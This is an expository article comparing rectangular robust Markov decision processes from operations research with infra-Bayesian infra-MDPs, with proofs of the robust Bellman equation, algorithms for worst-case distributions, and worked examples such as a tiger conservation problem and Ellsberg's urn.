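# Rectangular robust Markov decision processes and infra-MDPs compared

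## What are robust MDPs and infra-MDPs for?

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of someone who acts repeatedly in a system that responds partly by chance. Operations researchers have used MDPs since the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventories. MDPs also underlie most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. An ordinary MDP gives an exact probability for everything the system may do next. A robust MDP gives a set of probability distributions instead, and its solution is the plan with the best worst case. An infra-MDP is nearly the same object, but it comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that uses it as a hypothesis about the world.

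### The ordinary model

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. In each period the decision-maker sees the current state $s$, takes an action $a$ and collects a reward $r(s,a)$. The system then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The transition kernel $P$ gives one probability distribution over next states for each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

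Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives a reward $t$ periods away the weight $\gamma^t$, and the decision-maker wants to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 in every period for ever is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy may use everything the decision-maker has seen and done so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and time, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these policies may be randomized, meaning that it assigns probabilities to the actions and picks one by chance. Otherwise it is deterministic. Simple policies have practical advantages. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give the example of a clinic where the states are health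 conditions and the actions are treatments. A policy that chooses treatments at random would be hard to explain to the people who have to carry it out.

In an ordinary MDP the simplest policies are good enough. Write $V(s)$ for the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from state $s$. These values solve the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right].$$

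The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, under the best action. One can solve the equation by starting with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly replacing it with the result of putting it into the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the only solution. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, even among history-dependent policies. Whether a robust MDP keeps these properties depends on the shape of its set of kernels.

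### Why one estimated kernel can mislead

In practice, we have to estimate $P$. The obvious method is to count transitions in past data and use the observed frequencies in the Bellman equation as if they were the true probabilities. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, described this as the practice at the time and warned that it can seriously degrade performance.

Suppose a machine earns 1 in every period until it breaks, and it breaks for good with probability $p$ per period. Its value is $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is about 50 if $p = 0.01$ and about 25 if $p = 0.03$, so an error of two percentage points in $p$ halves the value. An error of this size is plausible. An engineer with records of one breakdown in 100 machine-periods would estimate $p$ at 0.01, but machines whose true rate is 0.03 have at most one breakdown in 100 machine-periods nearly one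 time in five.

Errors in the kernel affect every later period because the kernel acts again in each one. For a stationary policy with transition matrix $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$, the vector of values is $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$, and the inverse magnifies small errors, more so as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The machine's value is also a convex function of $p$, so an estimate of $p$ that is right on average gives a value that is too high on average. Mannor, Simester and colleagues analysed both the systematic error and the scatter in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*. Optimisation adds another error, because the maximum in the Bellman equation favours actions that happened to do well in the data.

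A Bayesian would put a probability distribution over the possible kernels and average over them. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, objected that this approach is difficult to apply because it needs perfect knowledge of the whole prior distribution.

### Credal sets, worst cases and Nature

Another option is to keep every distribution that the evidence leaves open. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, which ensures that it has a worst member, and "convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members. If $f$ is a reward that depends on an uncertain outcome, its worst-case expectation under a credal set $C$ is

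$$\mathbb{E}_C[f] = \min_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

An urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, of which at most 25 are red. The credal set for one draw contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 0.25. A ticket that pays 1 on red has a worst-case expectation of 0, and a ticket that pays 1 on black has a worst-case expectation of 0.75. Holding both tickets guarantees a payment of 1, which is more than the sum of their separate values, because the worst distribution for the red ticket (no red balls) differs from the worst distribution for the black ticket (25 red balls). Worst-case expectations therefore may not add up the way ordinary expectations do, and this matters a lot when decisions follow one another in time.

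For a single draw, a list of candidate distributions has the same worst-case expectation as the smallest credal set that contains it, so requiring convexity makes no difference. This is because the expectation under a mixture is a weighted average of the expectations under its components, which is never below the lowest of them.

A robust MDP applies the same idea to a whole course of action. It replaces the kernel $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of kernels. Write $J(\pi,P)$ for the expected discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns when the kernel is $P$. The problem becomes

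$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\; J(\pi,P).$$

The literature usually describes the inner minimum as the move of an opponent, Nature, who picks the worst distribution that the model allows. The minimum is useful even if the world is not hostile, because it gives a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's expected return whenever the true kernel lies in $\mathcal{U}$.

The model's rules for Nature affect what the decision-maker can guarantee. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, gives an example with two actions and two possible results, one worth 50 and the other 100. A single number $x$, between 0.1 and 0.9, is both the probability that the first action leads to the poor result and the probability that the second leads to the good one. If Nature sees the action before setting $x$, it can limit the decision-maker to an expected 55 whichever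 action is chosen. If Nature must set $x$ without seeing the action, choosing between the actions with a fair coin toss guarantees an expected 75, because changing $x$ lowers the expected value of one action by as much as it raises the other's.

### Plans that survive estimation error

In operations research, the uncertainty set is an input and the output is a plan. The idea goes back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973, who confined the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region with flat faces. Iyengar objected that the early papers did not explain how to construct the polytope, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times the work of solving the ordinary one. Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui addressed both problems by using the confidence region around a statistical estimate as the uncertainty set. Such a region might contain all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler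 divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) from the observed frequencies stays below some bound. With these sets, the robust problem takes only slightly more computation than the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui preferred them to plain intervals around each probability, which they thought could represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. Both full accounts appeared in 2005, and the abstract of Iyengar (2005) names rectangularity as the condition on which the theory rests. It means roughly that Nature's choice in one place does not restrict its choice in another. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, later tied the guarantee directly to the data. Their region contains the true parameters with a probability $1-\beta$ that the user picks in advance, and their policy has the highest worst-case performance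 over that region.

### Hypotheses for a world too big to describe

Infra-Bayesianism is motivated by a different problem, which more data would not fix. A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of the environment, and assigns each a prior probability. The problem is called realizable if the true environment is on the list with a prior probability above zero. In that case, a classical theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that the learner's predictions about future observations converge to the true probabilities. If the true environment is not on the list, the theorem does not apply and the predictions may never settle.

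A coin example shows how badly this can go. A learner assumes that the tosses are independent, with some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely at the start. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the learner ends up predicting heads with probability one half, which is wrong but tolerable. The coin could instead give one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the face that has just come up, but the next run, which is twice as long, consists entirely of the other face. The prediction takes about a third of the new run to return to even odds, and this pattern repeats however many tosses the learner sees.

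In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy argue that an agent in the real world is always in this position. The world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents more complex than it is, so no hypothesis the agent can compute will describe all of it. They propose letting a hypothesis be a closed convex set of distributions, which specifies some property of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "Every other bit is a 0" contains every distribution over bit sequences that has this property. An agent that has learned it can exploit the predictable bits while preparing for the worst on the others. An infra-MDP is a hypothesis of this kind for an agent that acts. Its kernel returns a credal set for each state and action.

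The sets serve a different purpose here than in operations research. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, observe that most work on reinforcement learning with robust MDPs takes the uncertainty set to be a ball around a known nominal model and trains the agent on that model. The nominal model is typically a simulator, and the ball allows for the gap between simulation and reality, so the method needs a good simulator. Appel and Kosoy want an agent that learns directly from the real world and has to find out which of many sets describes that world. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, who may also react to what the robot did earlier.

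The difficulty remains even with incomplete hypotheses. A very loose set is easy to state and almost always contains the true environment, but the guarantee it supports may be useless. A set tight enough to be useful may take a lot of detail to specify. How much the approach helps in practice depends on whether the world has properties that are both simple to state and useful to know.

### The tiger population

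Brittany Gelb's introductory sequence of posts, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A conservation group looks after a population of Sumatran tigers, which is either extant or extinct. Each year the group either manages the population, with patrols against poaching, or does nothing and spends the money elsewhere. Extinction is permanent.

Under management, poaching is low, and the group can estimate the yearly risk of extinction fairly well, at 0.06. Without management, the risk depends on how well the core groups of tigers are connected. The best estimate is 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes with factors such as prey supply, so the group specifies only the range. The credal set for doing nothing contains every distribution that gives extinction a probability from 0.08 to 0.2.

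The reward is 1 for a year with living tigers, minus 0.2 if there is management, and 0 for a year without tigers.

| State | Action | Probability of being extinct next year | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extant | Manage | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Extant | Do nothing | anything from 0.08 to 0.2 | 1 |
| Extinct | Either | 1 | 0 |

Management therefore gives up 0.2 a year to lower the risk of extinction by between 2 and 14 percentage points. The interval is consistent with either a true risk that is fixed but unknown or one that can change from year to year.

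Gelb simplified the problem. According to *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, the group in the original study by Chadès and colleagues cannot observe the state directly and has a third action, a survey.

Gelb also counts losses where the table counts rewards, and this difference runs through the whole literature. An agent that wants high rewards fears the minimum over a credal set, and an agent that wants low losses fears the maximum. Infra-Bayesian authors mark the choice with a prefix, "infra" for the infimum and "supra" for the supremum, so Gelb's "supra-MDP" is an infra-MDP in terms of losses. Nilim and El Ghaoui likewise work with costs and maxima. Rewards and minima are the convention here. If losses $L$ lie between 0 and 1, setting $r = 1 - L$ translates one into the other:

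$$\max_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_\mu[L] = 1 - \min_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r].$$

Changing the sign also converts costs to rewards when the costs have no upper bound. In the tiger example, the losses are 0.2 for a year of management, 0 for a year of doing nothing while the tigers survive, and 1 for a year without tigers. Policies rank in the same order whether the problem is written with losses or rewards.

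## How is a rectangular robust MDP solved?

The tiger example has one uncertain number, so its worst case is easy to find. A larger problem may have an uncertain distribution for each of a thousand state-action pairs, and Nature chooses all of them. Searching through whole kernels is then infeasible, since even two candidates per pair give $2^{1000}$ combinations. Rectangularity lets us instead find the worst distribution for each pair separately.

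### A product of sets

An uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is (s,a)-rectangular if every state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ of distributions over next states, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every way of picking one distribution from each:

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{U}_{s,a}.$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ is rectangular if, for any two kernels in it, every kernel built by copying some entries from the first and the rest from the second is also in $\mathcal{U}$.

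The tiger set passes the test because only one of its entries varies. A machine with a good lubricant breaks down with probability 0.01 when new and 0.05 when worn. With a bad lubricant, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.15. If nobody knows which lubricant the machine contains, the uncertainty set has two kernels. This set fails the test because the product also contains (0.01, 0.15) and (0.03, 0.05), which neither lubricant produces.

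Iyengar took the rectangularity condition from Epstein and Schneider's work on choice under ambiguity and stated it as a product over periods as well as state-action pairs. Nature's choice in one period therefore does not restrict its later choices, even if the same state and action occur again.

### The robust Bellman operator

The robust version of the Bellman equation puts a minimum in front of the expected value of the next state. For any vector $v$ that assigns a number to each state, define

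$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \right].$$

Robust value iteration applies the robust Bellman operator $T$ repeatedly to any first guess. It converges because $T$ is a contraction with factor $\gamma$.

Let $v$ and $w$ be two guesses, and let $d$ be the largest difference between them at any state. Under any single distribution $p$, the expected value of $v$ exceeds that of $w$ by at most $d$, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. The same bound holds for the minima. If $q$ is the worst distribution for $w$, then

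$$\min_{p}\, \mathbb{E}_p[v] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[v] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[w] + d \;=\; \min_{p}\, \mathbb{E}_p[w] + d.$$

Multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding the reward gives a bound of $\gamma d$ for each action. Taking the maximum over actions preserves this bound, so $(Tv)(s) \le (Tw)(s) + \gamma d$ in every state. Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives the reverse inequality. One application of $T$ therefore shrinks the largest difference to at most $\gamma d$. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one vector $V^*$ satisfies $TV^* = V^*$, and the error after $k$ passes is at most $\gamma^k$ times the error of the first guess.

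This proof does not use the product structure. Grand-Clément points out that every compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not, has a robust Bellman operator, and that this operator is a contraction. The recursion therefore always produces an answer. We need rectangularity to show that this answer is the value of the original problem, in which Nature picks a whole kernel.

### Moving the minimum inside

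Two periods are enough to show how this works. The decision-maker starts in $s_0$ and takes action $a_0$, moves to some state $s_1$, and takes the action $a(s_1)$ that a fixed policy prescribes there. Let $v(s_2)$ be the value of ending in $s_2$. Nature chooses a distribution $p$ for the first move and a distribution $q_{s_1}$ for each state in which the second move might start. It minimises

$$r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma \sum_{s_1} p(s_1) \Big[\, r(s_1,a(s_1)) + \gamma \sum_{s_2} q_{s_1}(s_2)\, v(s_2) \Big].$$

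1. Because the set is a product, the choice of $p$ leaves the same options open for every $q_{s_1}$. Nature can therefore minimise over the second-period distributions first, with $p$ held fixed, and over $p$ afterwards.
2. With $p$ fixed, each bracket contains only its own $q_{s_1}$, and its weight $p(s_1)$ is never negative. The smallest possible sum is therefore the sum of the smallest possible brackets, and the minimum over each $q_{s_1}$ moves inside the first sum.
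3. Each bracket, once minimised, is the worst-case value of continuing from $s_1$. Only the minimum over $p$ remains, and the expression has become one step of the robust recursion.

In the lubricant example, the first step fails. If Nature picks the distribution for a bad lubricant while the machine is new, it also fixes the distribution for the worn machine, so the options for the second minimisation depend on the outcome of the first.

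In the two-period argument, Nature can choose afresh each time. A second argument shows that this freedom does not help Nature over the infinite horizon. For each pair $(s,a)$, let $P^*_{s,a}$ be a distribution in $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ that minimises the expected value of $V^*$. Together these distributions form a kernel $P^*$, which belongs to $\mathcal{U}$ because $\mathcal{U}$ is a product. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that takes, in each state, an action attaining the maximum in the robust Bellman equation.

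If Nature uses $P^*$ throughout, the decision-maker faces an ordinary MDP. Its Bellman equation has $V^*$ as its solution, so no policy earns more than $V^*(s)$ from state $s$, even if it uses the whole history. If the decision-maker uses $\pi^*$, any distribution that Nature picks leaves at least $V^*(s)$, counting the immediate reward and the discounted $V^*$ of the next state. Repeating this step period by period shows that $\pi^*$ guarantees $V^*(s)$ even when Nature changes its choice every time. Hence

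$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi,P) \;=\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \max_{\pi} J(\pi,P).$$

This equality, called duality, means that the order of play makes no difference. Nature could announce its kernel in advance, and the decision-maker would still earn no more than the guaranteed amount. The policy $\pi^*$ is stationary, deterministic, and optimal from every starting state. The proof never mixes two distributions, so the sets $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ need not be convex.

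### The theorems of 2005

Parts of this theory are older. According to Iyengar, Satia gave the infinite-horizon recursion for finite problems in 1968 but did not explicitly prove that its solution is the robust value. Iyengar also says that a 2002 report by Nilim and El Ghaoui gave a robust Bellman equation without discussing the structure that makes it valid.

Iyengar's theorems allow countably many states and actions. With a finite horizon, the robust recursion gives the best worst-case value over all history-dependent randomized policies, and deterministic Markov policies achieve that value or come arbitrarily close to it. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the operator is a contraction whose fixed point is the robust value. For any positive tolerance, some stationary deterministic policy comes within that tolerance of the robust value. With finitely many actions, a stationary deterministic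 policy attains it exactly.

Nilim and El Ghaoui published their full account, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, in 2005. Their shorter conference paper treats the problem as a game between the controller and Nature, with finitely many states and actions. In it, they state that duality holds over a finite horizon when Nature may change the kernel each period, and that the value is the same if the two sides take turns. For the discounted infinite horizon, they state that duality holds, that a stationary optimal policy exists, and that restricting either side to stationary choices leaves the value unchanged. Over a finite horizon, Nature may do slightly less damage if it must keep to one kernel than if it can vary it, but with discounting this gap shrinks geometrically, at rate $\gamma$, as the horizon grows.

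### The tigers, solved

Let the discount factor be 0.9. The value of extinction is 0, so the only unknown is the value $v$ of a living population. Since $v$ is positive, Nature's worst choice when the group does nothing is always the top of the range, 0.2. With the risk of 0.06 under management, the robust Bellman equation is

$$v = \max\{\, 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.94\, v,\;\; 1 + 0.9 \times 0.8\, v \,\} = \max\{\, 0.8 + 0.846\, v,\;\; 1 + 0.72\, v \,\}.$$

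Managing every year is worth $0.8/(1-0.846) = 0.8/0.154$, or about 5.19. Doing nothing every year, with a yearly extinction probability $p$, is worth $1/(0.1 + 0.9p)$, which is 5.81 if $p = 0.08$ but 3.57 if $p = 0.2$. A planner who trusts the optimistic end of the range does nothing, while a robust planner manages. Substituting $v = 5.19$ into the equation confirms the robust choice, since managing gives 5.19 again and doing nothing for one year before returning to management gives about 4.74.

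The two plans are equally good at an extinction probability of about 0.103. A planner using a point estimate would therefore choose differently from the robust planner only if the estimate were below 0.103. At the midpoint of the range, 0.14, managing is also better. Compared with doing nothing, the robust plan loses 0.62 if the true probability is 0.08 and gains 1.62 if it is 0.2.

If value iteration starts from zero, the value after $k$ passes is the best guarantee for a group that plans only $k$ years ahead.

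| Pass | Manage | Do nothing, at worst | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.646 | 1.720 | 1.720 |
| 3 | 2.255 | 2.238 | 2.255 |
| 4 | 2.708 | 2.624 | 2.708 |
| Limit | 5.195 | 4.740 | 5.195 |

With one or two years left, doing nothing is better even in the worst case, because too little time remains to recover the cost of patrols. With three or more years left, managing is better.

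### How many passes, and what else works

The number of passes depends mainly on the discount factor. The contraction bound guarantees that the error falls by a factor of 1,000 within 66 passes if $\gamma = 0.9$, and within 688 if $\gamma = 0.99$. Iteration can stop once a pass changes no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, because the values are then within $\varepsilon$ of the solution.

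Policy iteration is often faster when $\gamma$ is close to 1. It alternates between computing the worst-case values of the current policy and improving the policy against those values. Grand-Clément describes the first step as an MDP in which Nature is the decision-maker. Nature's actions in each state are the allowed distributions, and its rewards are the original ones with the sign reversed. Solving this second MDP in every round takes a lot of computation. The usual shortcut for ordinary MDPs is to evaluate each policy only roughly, but Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann note in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* that several natural variants can cycle for ever in the robust case. They give a version that provably converges at rate $\gamma$.

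Linear programming, the other standard method for ordinary MDPs, is harder to extend to robust MDPs. It relies on the Bellman operator being convex, which holds for ordinary MDPs because the operator is a maximum of linear functions. The robust operator is a maximum of minima, which in general is neither convex nor concave.

### Finding the worst distribution

Each pass must minimise $\sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s')$ over $p$ in $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ for every state-action pair. An ordinary update computes this sum for a known $p$, which takes about $n$ operations when there are $n$ possible next states. The minimisation adds computation, and how much depends on the shape of $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$.

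Suppose three next states have values 0, 5 and 10 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The nominal expected value is then 5.5.

**Intervals.** Each probability has a lower and an upper limit. To find the worst distribution, we give every state its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability in order of value, filling the lowest-value state to its upper limit before moving to the next. No allowed distribution is worse, because probability above the lower limits goes to a better state only when the worse states are full. If each probability may differ from its nominal value by 0.1, the lower limits are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3 to hand out. The worst state gets 0.2 and the middle state gets 0.1. The result is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), with expectation 4.5. The slowest step is sorting the states by value, which takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations. Ho and colleagues credit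 Givan and colleagues (2000) with a method of this speed.

**L1 balls.** The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Moving probability $m$ from one state to another gives a distance of $2m$, so within a ball of radius $\kappa$ Nature can move $\kappa/2$. It moves this probability to the state of lowest value, taking it from the best states first. With $\kappa = 0.2$, Nature moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which again gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). With $\kappa = 0.8$, it moves all 0.3 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), with expectation 2. As before, the running time is $O(n \log n)$ because of the sorting, as Iyengar showed.

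**Kullback–Leibler sets.** Here the set contains every $p$ whose divergence $\sum_{s'} p(s')\ln\big(p(s')/q(s')\big)$ from the nominal distribution $q$ is at most $t$. Introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for this limit and set the derivative with respect to each $p(s')$ to zero. The worst distribution then has the form

$$p(s') \;\propto\; q(s')\, e^{-v(s')/\lambda}.$$

Nature scales down the probability of each state exponentially in its value. Substituting this form back leaves a problem with a single unknown:

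$$\min_{p}\, \mathbb{E}_p[v] \;=\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{ -\lambda t - \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{-v/\lambda}\right] \right\}.$$

The function in braces is concave in $\lambda$, so bisection finds its maximum. Each step computes the slope at the middle of an interval and keeps the half that contains the maximum. A step takes about $n$ operations, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. In the example, a limit of $t = 0.0405$ gives $\lambda \approx 12.3$ and again the distribution (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The results differ for larger sets, because the L1 ball lets Nature remove all probability from the best state, while the exponential form leaves some on every state for any positive $\lambda$.

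Iyengar chooses the limit $t$ to match a confidence level. For a pair observed $N$ times, $2N$ times the divergence between the true distribution and the observed frequencies approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With three next states, a limit of 0.0405 corresponds to 95% confidence after about 74 observations.

**Likelihood sets.** Nilim and El Ghaoui also reverse the order of the two distributions in the divergence, which gives the set of all kernels under which the observed data are sufficiently likely. Bisection works here too and takes a similar amount of computation. The order matters for transitions missing from the data. If $q(s') = 0$, a Kullback–Leibler set of the first kind forces $p(s') = 0$, so an unobserved disaster stays impossible, whereas a likelihood set lets Nature give it some probability.

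Approximating the Kullback–Leibler set can change the guarantee. The set with $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-q(s'))^2/q(s') \le t$ lies inside the Kullback–Leibler set with the same $t$, so the guarantee covers fewer kernels. It covers more with an L1 ball of radius $\sqrt{2t}$, which contains the Kullback–Leibler set. In the example, this ball has radius 0.285 and lowers the worst-case expectation from 4.5 to about 4.08.

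| Set for one state-action pair | Method | Cost with $n$ next states |
|---|---|---|
| One known distribution | Weighted sum | $O(n)$ |
| List of $K$ distributions | Try each | $O(Kn)$ |
| Intervals | Sort, fill from the worst state up | $O(n\log n)$ |
| L1 ball | Sort, move probability to the worst state | $O(n\log n)$ |
| Squared-difference set | Sort, solve quadratic equations | $O(n\log n)$ |
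| Kullback–Leibler or likelihood set | Bisection to accuracy $\delta$ | $O(n\log(1/\delta))$ |

Iyengar timed robust value iteration with the squared-difference sets against ordinary value iteration, on random problems with 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. With 500 states, both needed a little over 150 passes, and the robust version took nearly twice as long. With 2,000 states, it took almost five times as long, 650 seconds against 136. Iyengar called these results preliminary, and the code was not optimised.

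In a separate test, Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the decision-maker must choose when to stop a process and collect a reward. He used Kullback–Leibler sets at various confidence levels. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the nominal model, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. Because each policy is optimal by its own standard, the robust policy could not have earned more under the nominal model or had a lower worst-case value. The sizes of the differences are more informative, though they come from only three simulated problems.

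### Linking the actions of one state

An (s,a)-rectangular set lets Nature respond to the action. This can be too pessimistic, because the errors for different actions in one state may have a common cause, or may be unlikely to be large all at once. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked with a broader class, which Le Tallec had also studied in 2007. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{U}_s,$$

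where each member of $\mathcal{U}_s$ is a full list of distributions, one for every action in state $s$. Nature's choices in different states remain independent, but within a state $\mathcal{U}_s$ can tie the distributions for different actions together. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. In terms of play, Nature now knows the state and the decision-maker's policy but commits itself before the policy's random draw picks an action.

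The operator has to allow for randomized choices. Let $x(a)$ be the probability of taking action $a$ in the current state. Then

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{x}\; \min_{(p_a) \in \mathcal{U}_s} \sum_a x(a)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_a(s')\, v(s') \Big].$$

If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, each $p_a$ varies independently of the others, so the minimum moves inside the sum over actions. The sum is then a weighted average of fixed numbers, which is never more than the largest of them, so randomizing cannot help. If the set links the actions, the minimum has to stay outside the sum, and randomizing can help, as in the earlier example with results worth 50 and 100.

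An example from Grand-Clément makes the difference as large as possible. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, while action 2 leads to the good state with probability $1-p$. Nature may choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. If the decision-maker always takes action 1, Nature sets $p = 0$, and if the decision-maker always takes action 2, it sets $p = 1$. Either way, the guaranteed probability of reaching the good state is zero. If the decision-maker takes action 1 with probability $x$, the probability of reaching the good state is

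$$xp + (1-x)(1-p),$$

and its minimum over $p$ is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. A fair coin makes this one half, and no other $x$ does as well. If the good state pays 1, the bad state pays 0 and both lead back to the start, the coin guarantees a discounted reward of $0.45/0.19$, or about 2.37, at $\gamma = 0.9$. Had Nature been free to choose a separate probability for each action, as in an (s,a)-rectangular set, it could have made both actions fail, and no policy would have guaranteed anything.

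For compact, convex, s-rectangular sets, duality holds and some stationary policy is optimal, although it may have to randomize. Without convexity, there may be no optimal stationary policy. Suppose instead that $p$ must be either 0 or 1 and never changes. The set is still s-rectangular but no longer convex. The decision-maker can toss a coin on the first visit and learn $p$ from where the action leads. From then on it can reach the good state every time, which guarantees about 4.29 instead of 2.37. No stationary policy can do this, because its choices cannot depend on the first result. When the set is convex, Nature can choose $p = 1/2$, and the first result reveals nothing useful.

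Even in tiny problems, an optimal policy can require irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of one half, in which the only optimal policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 0.73. In practice, algorithms approximate such probabilities.

A common way to link actions is to give Nature one budget for all the deviations in a state. Suppose each of two actions nominally reaches the good state with probability 0.8, and Nature may shift a total of 0.2 of probability from the good state to the bad one. If the policy is deterministic, Nature uses the whole budget on the chosen action and lowers the probability to 0.6. A policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 limits the damage, since Nature can lower the average only to 0.7, however it divides the budget.

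The same example shows how to compute the update efficiently. By duality, the value is the same if Nature moves first and minimizes the value of the best action. The algorithm guesses a target value and computes, for each action, the smallest deviation that lowers the action's value to the target. If these deviations sum to at most the budget, Nature can reach the target, so the next guess should be lower. Otherwise it should be higher. In the example, a target of 0.7 requires a shift of 0.1 for each action, which uses the budget exactly.

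Wiesemann and colleagues solved each update with a general-purpose solver, which suits only small problems. Ho and colleagues used bisection to break the s-rectangular update for L1 budgets into a series of (s,a)-rectangular ones, with a running time only slightly worse than linear in the numbers of states and actions. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) extended the approach to squared distances and to divergences such as Kullback–Leibler. Its algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and were often only a logarithmic factor slower than the methods for ordinary MDPs.

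## What does rectangularity have to do with consistent choice over time?

The robust Bellman equation values each future state by its own worst case, which is how the decision-maker will judge it on arrival. A planner who instead takes a single worst case over the whole future may make a plan and then, on reaching some state, no longer want to follow it. Choice is dynamically consistent if a plan preferred beforehand is still preferred once information arrives. An agent with one probability distribution who updates by Bayes' rule is always consistent, because today's expectation is the average of tomorrow's conditional expectations. An agent with a set of distributions may be inconsistent, and *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) shows that the sets that guarantee consistency are the rectangular ones.

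### An urn and a change of mind

The usual example of inconsistency is a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 blue or green in an unknown proportion. If someone draws one ball, red has probability 1/3, blue has some probability $b$ between 0 and 2/3, and green has the rest, $2/3 - b$. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) uses this urn to compare two bets. One pays 1 if the ball is blue or green, and the other pays 1 if it is red or green.

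Beforehand, "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3 whatever $b$ is. "Red or green" wins with probability $1-b$, which may be as low as 1/3. An agent that maximizes its worst-case probability of winning therefore chooses "blue or green".

Before the bets pay out, the agent will learn whether the ball is green. If it is, both bets pay 1. If it is not, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set separately. The probability of red becomes

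$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + b},$$

which lies between 1/3 and 1, so the probability of blue may now be 0. "Blue or green" is worth 0 and "red or green" is worth 1/3, and the agent wants to switch. It could have foreseen this before the draw. (If $b = 2/3$, green has probability zero and Bayes' rule does not apply to the news "green". Leaving out that endpoint avoids the problem and the reversal remains.)

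The reversal also occurs with a narrower range, as in Epstein and Schneider's own version, which has between 15 and 45 blue balls. Beforehand, "blue or green" is worth 2/3 and "red or green" is worth 1/2. After "not green", they are worth 1/3 and 2/5.

This happens because a bet on both blue and green is a hedge, since fewer blue balls means more green ones. The news "not green" removes one side of the hedge, so the worst case becomes an urn without blue balls. The minimum taken before the news includes the two-in-three chance of winning on green in that urn, which the minimum taken afterwards leaves out.

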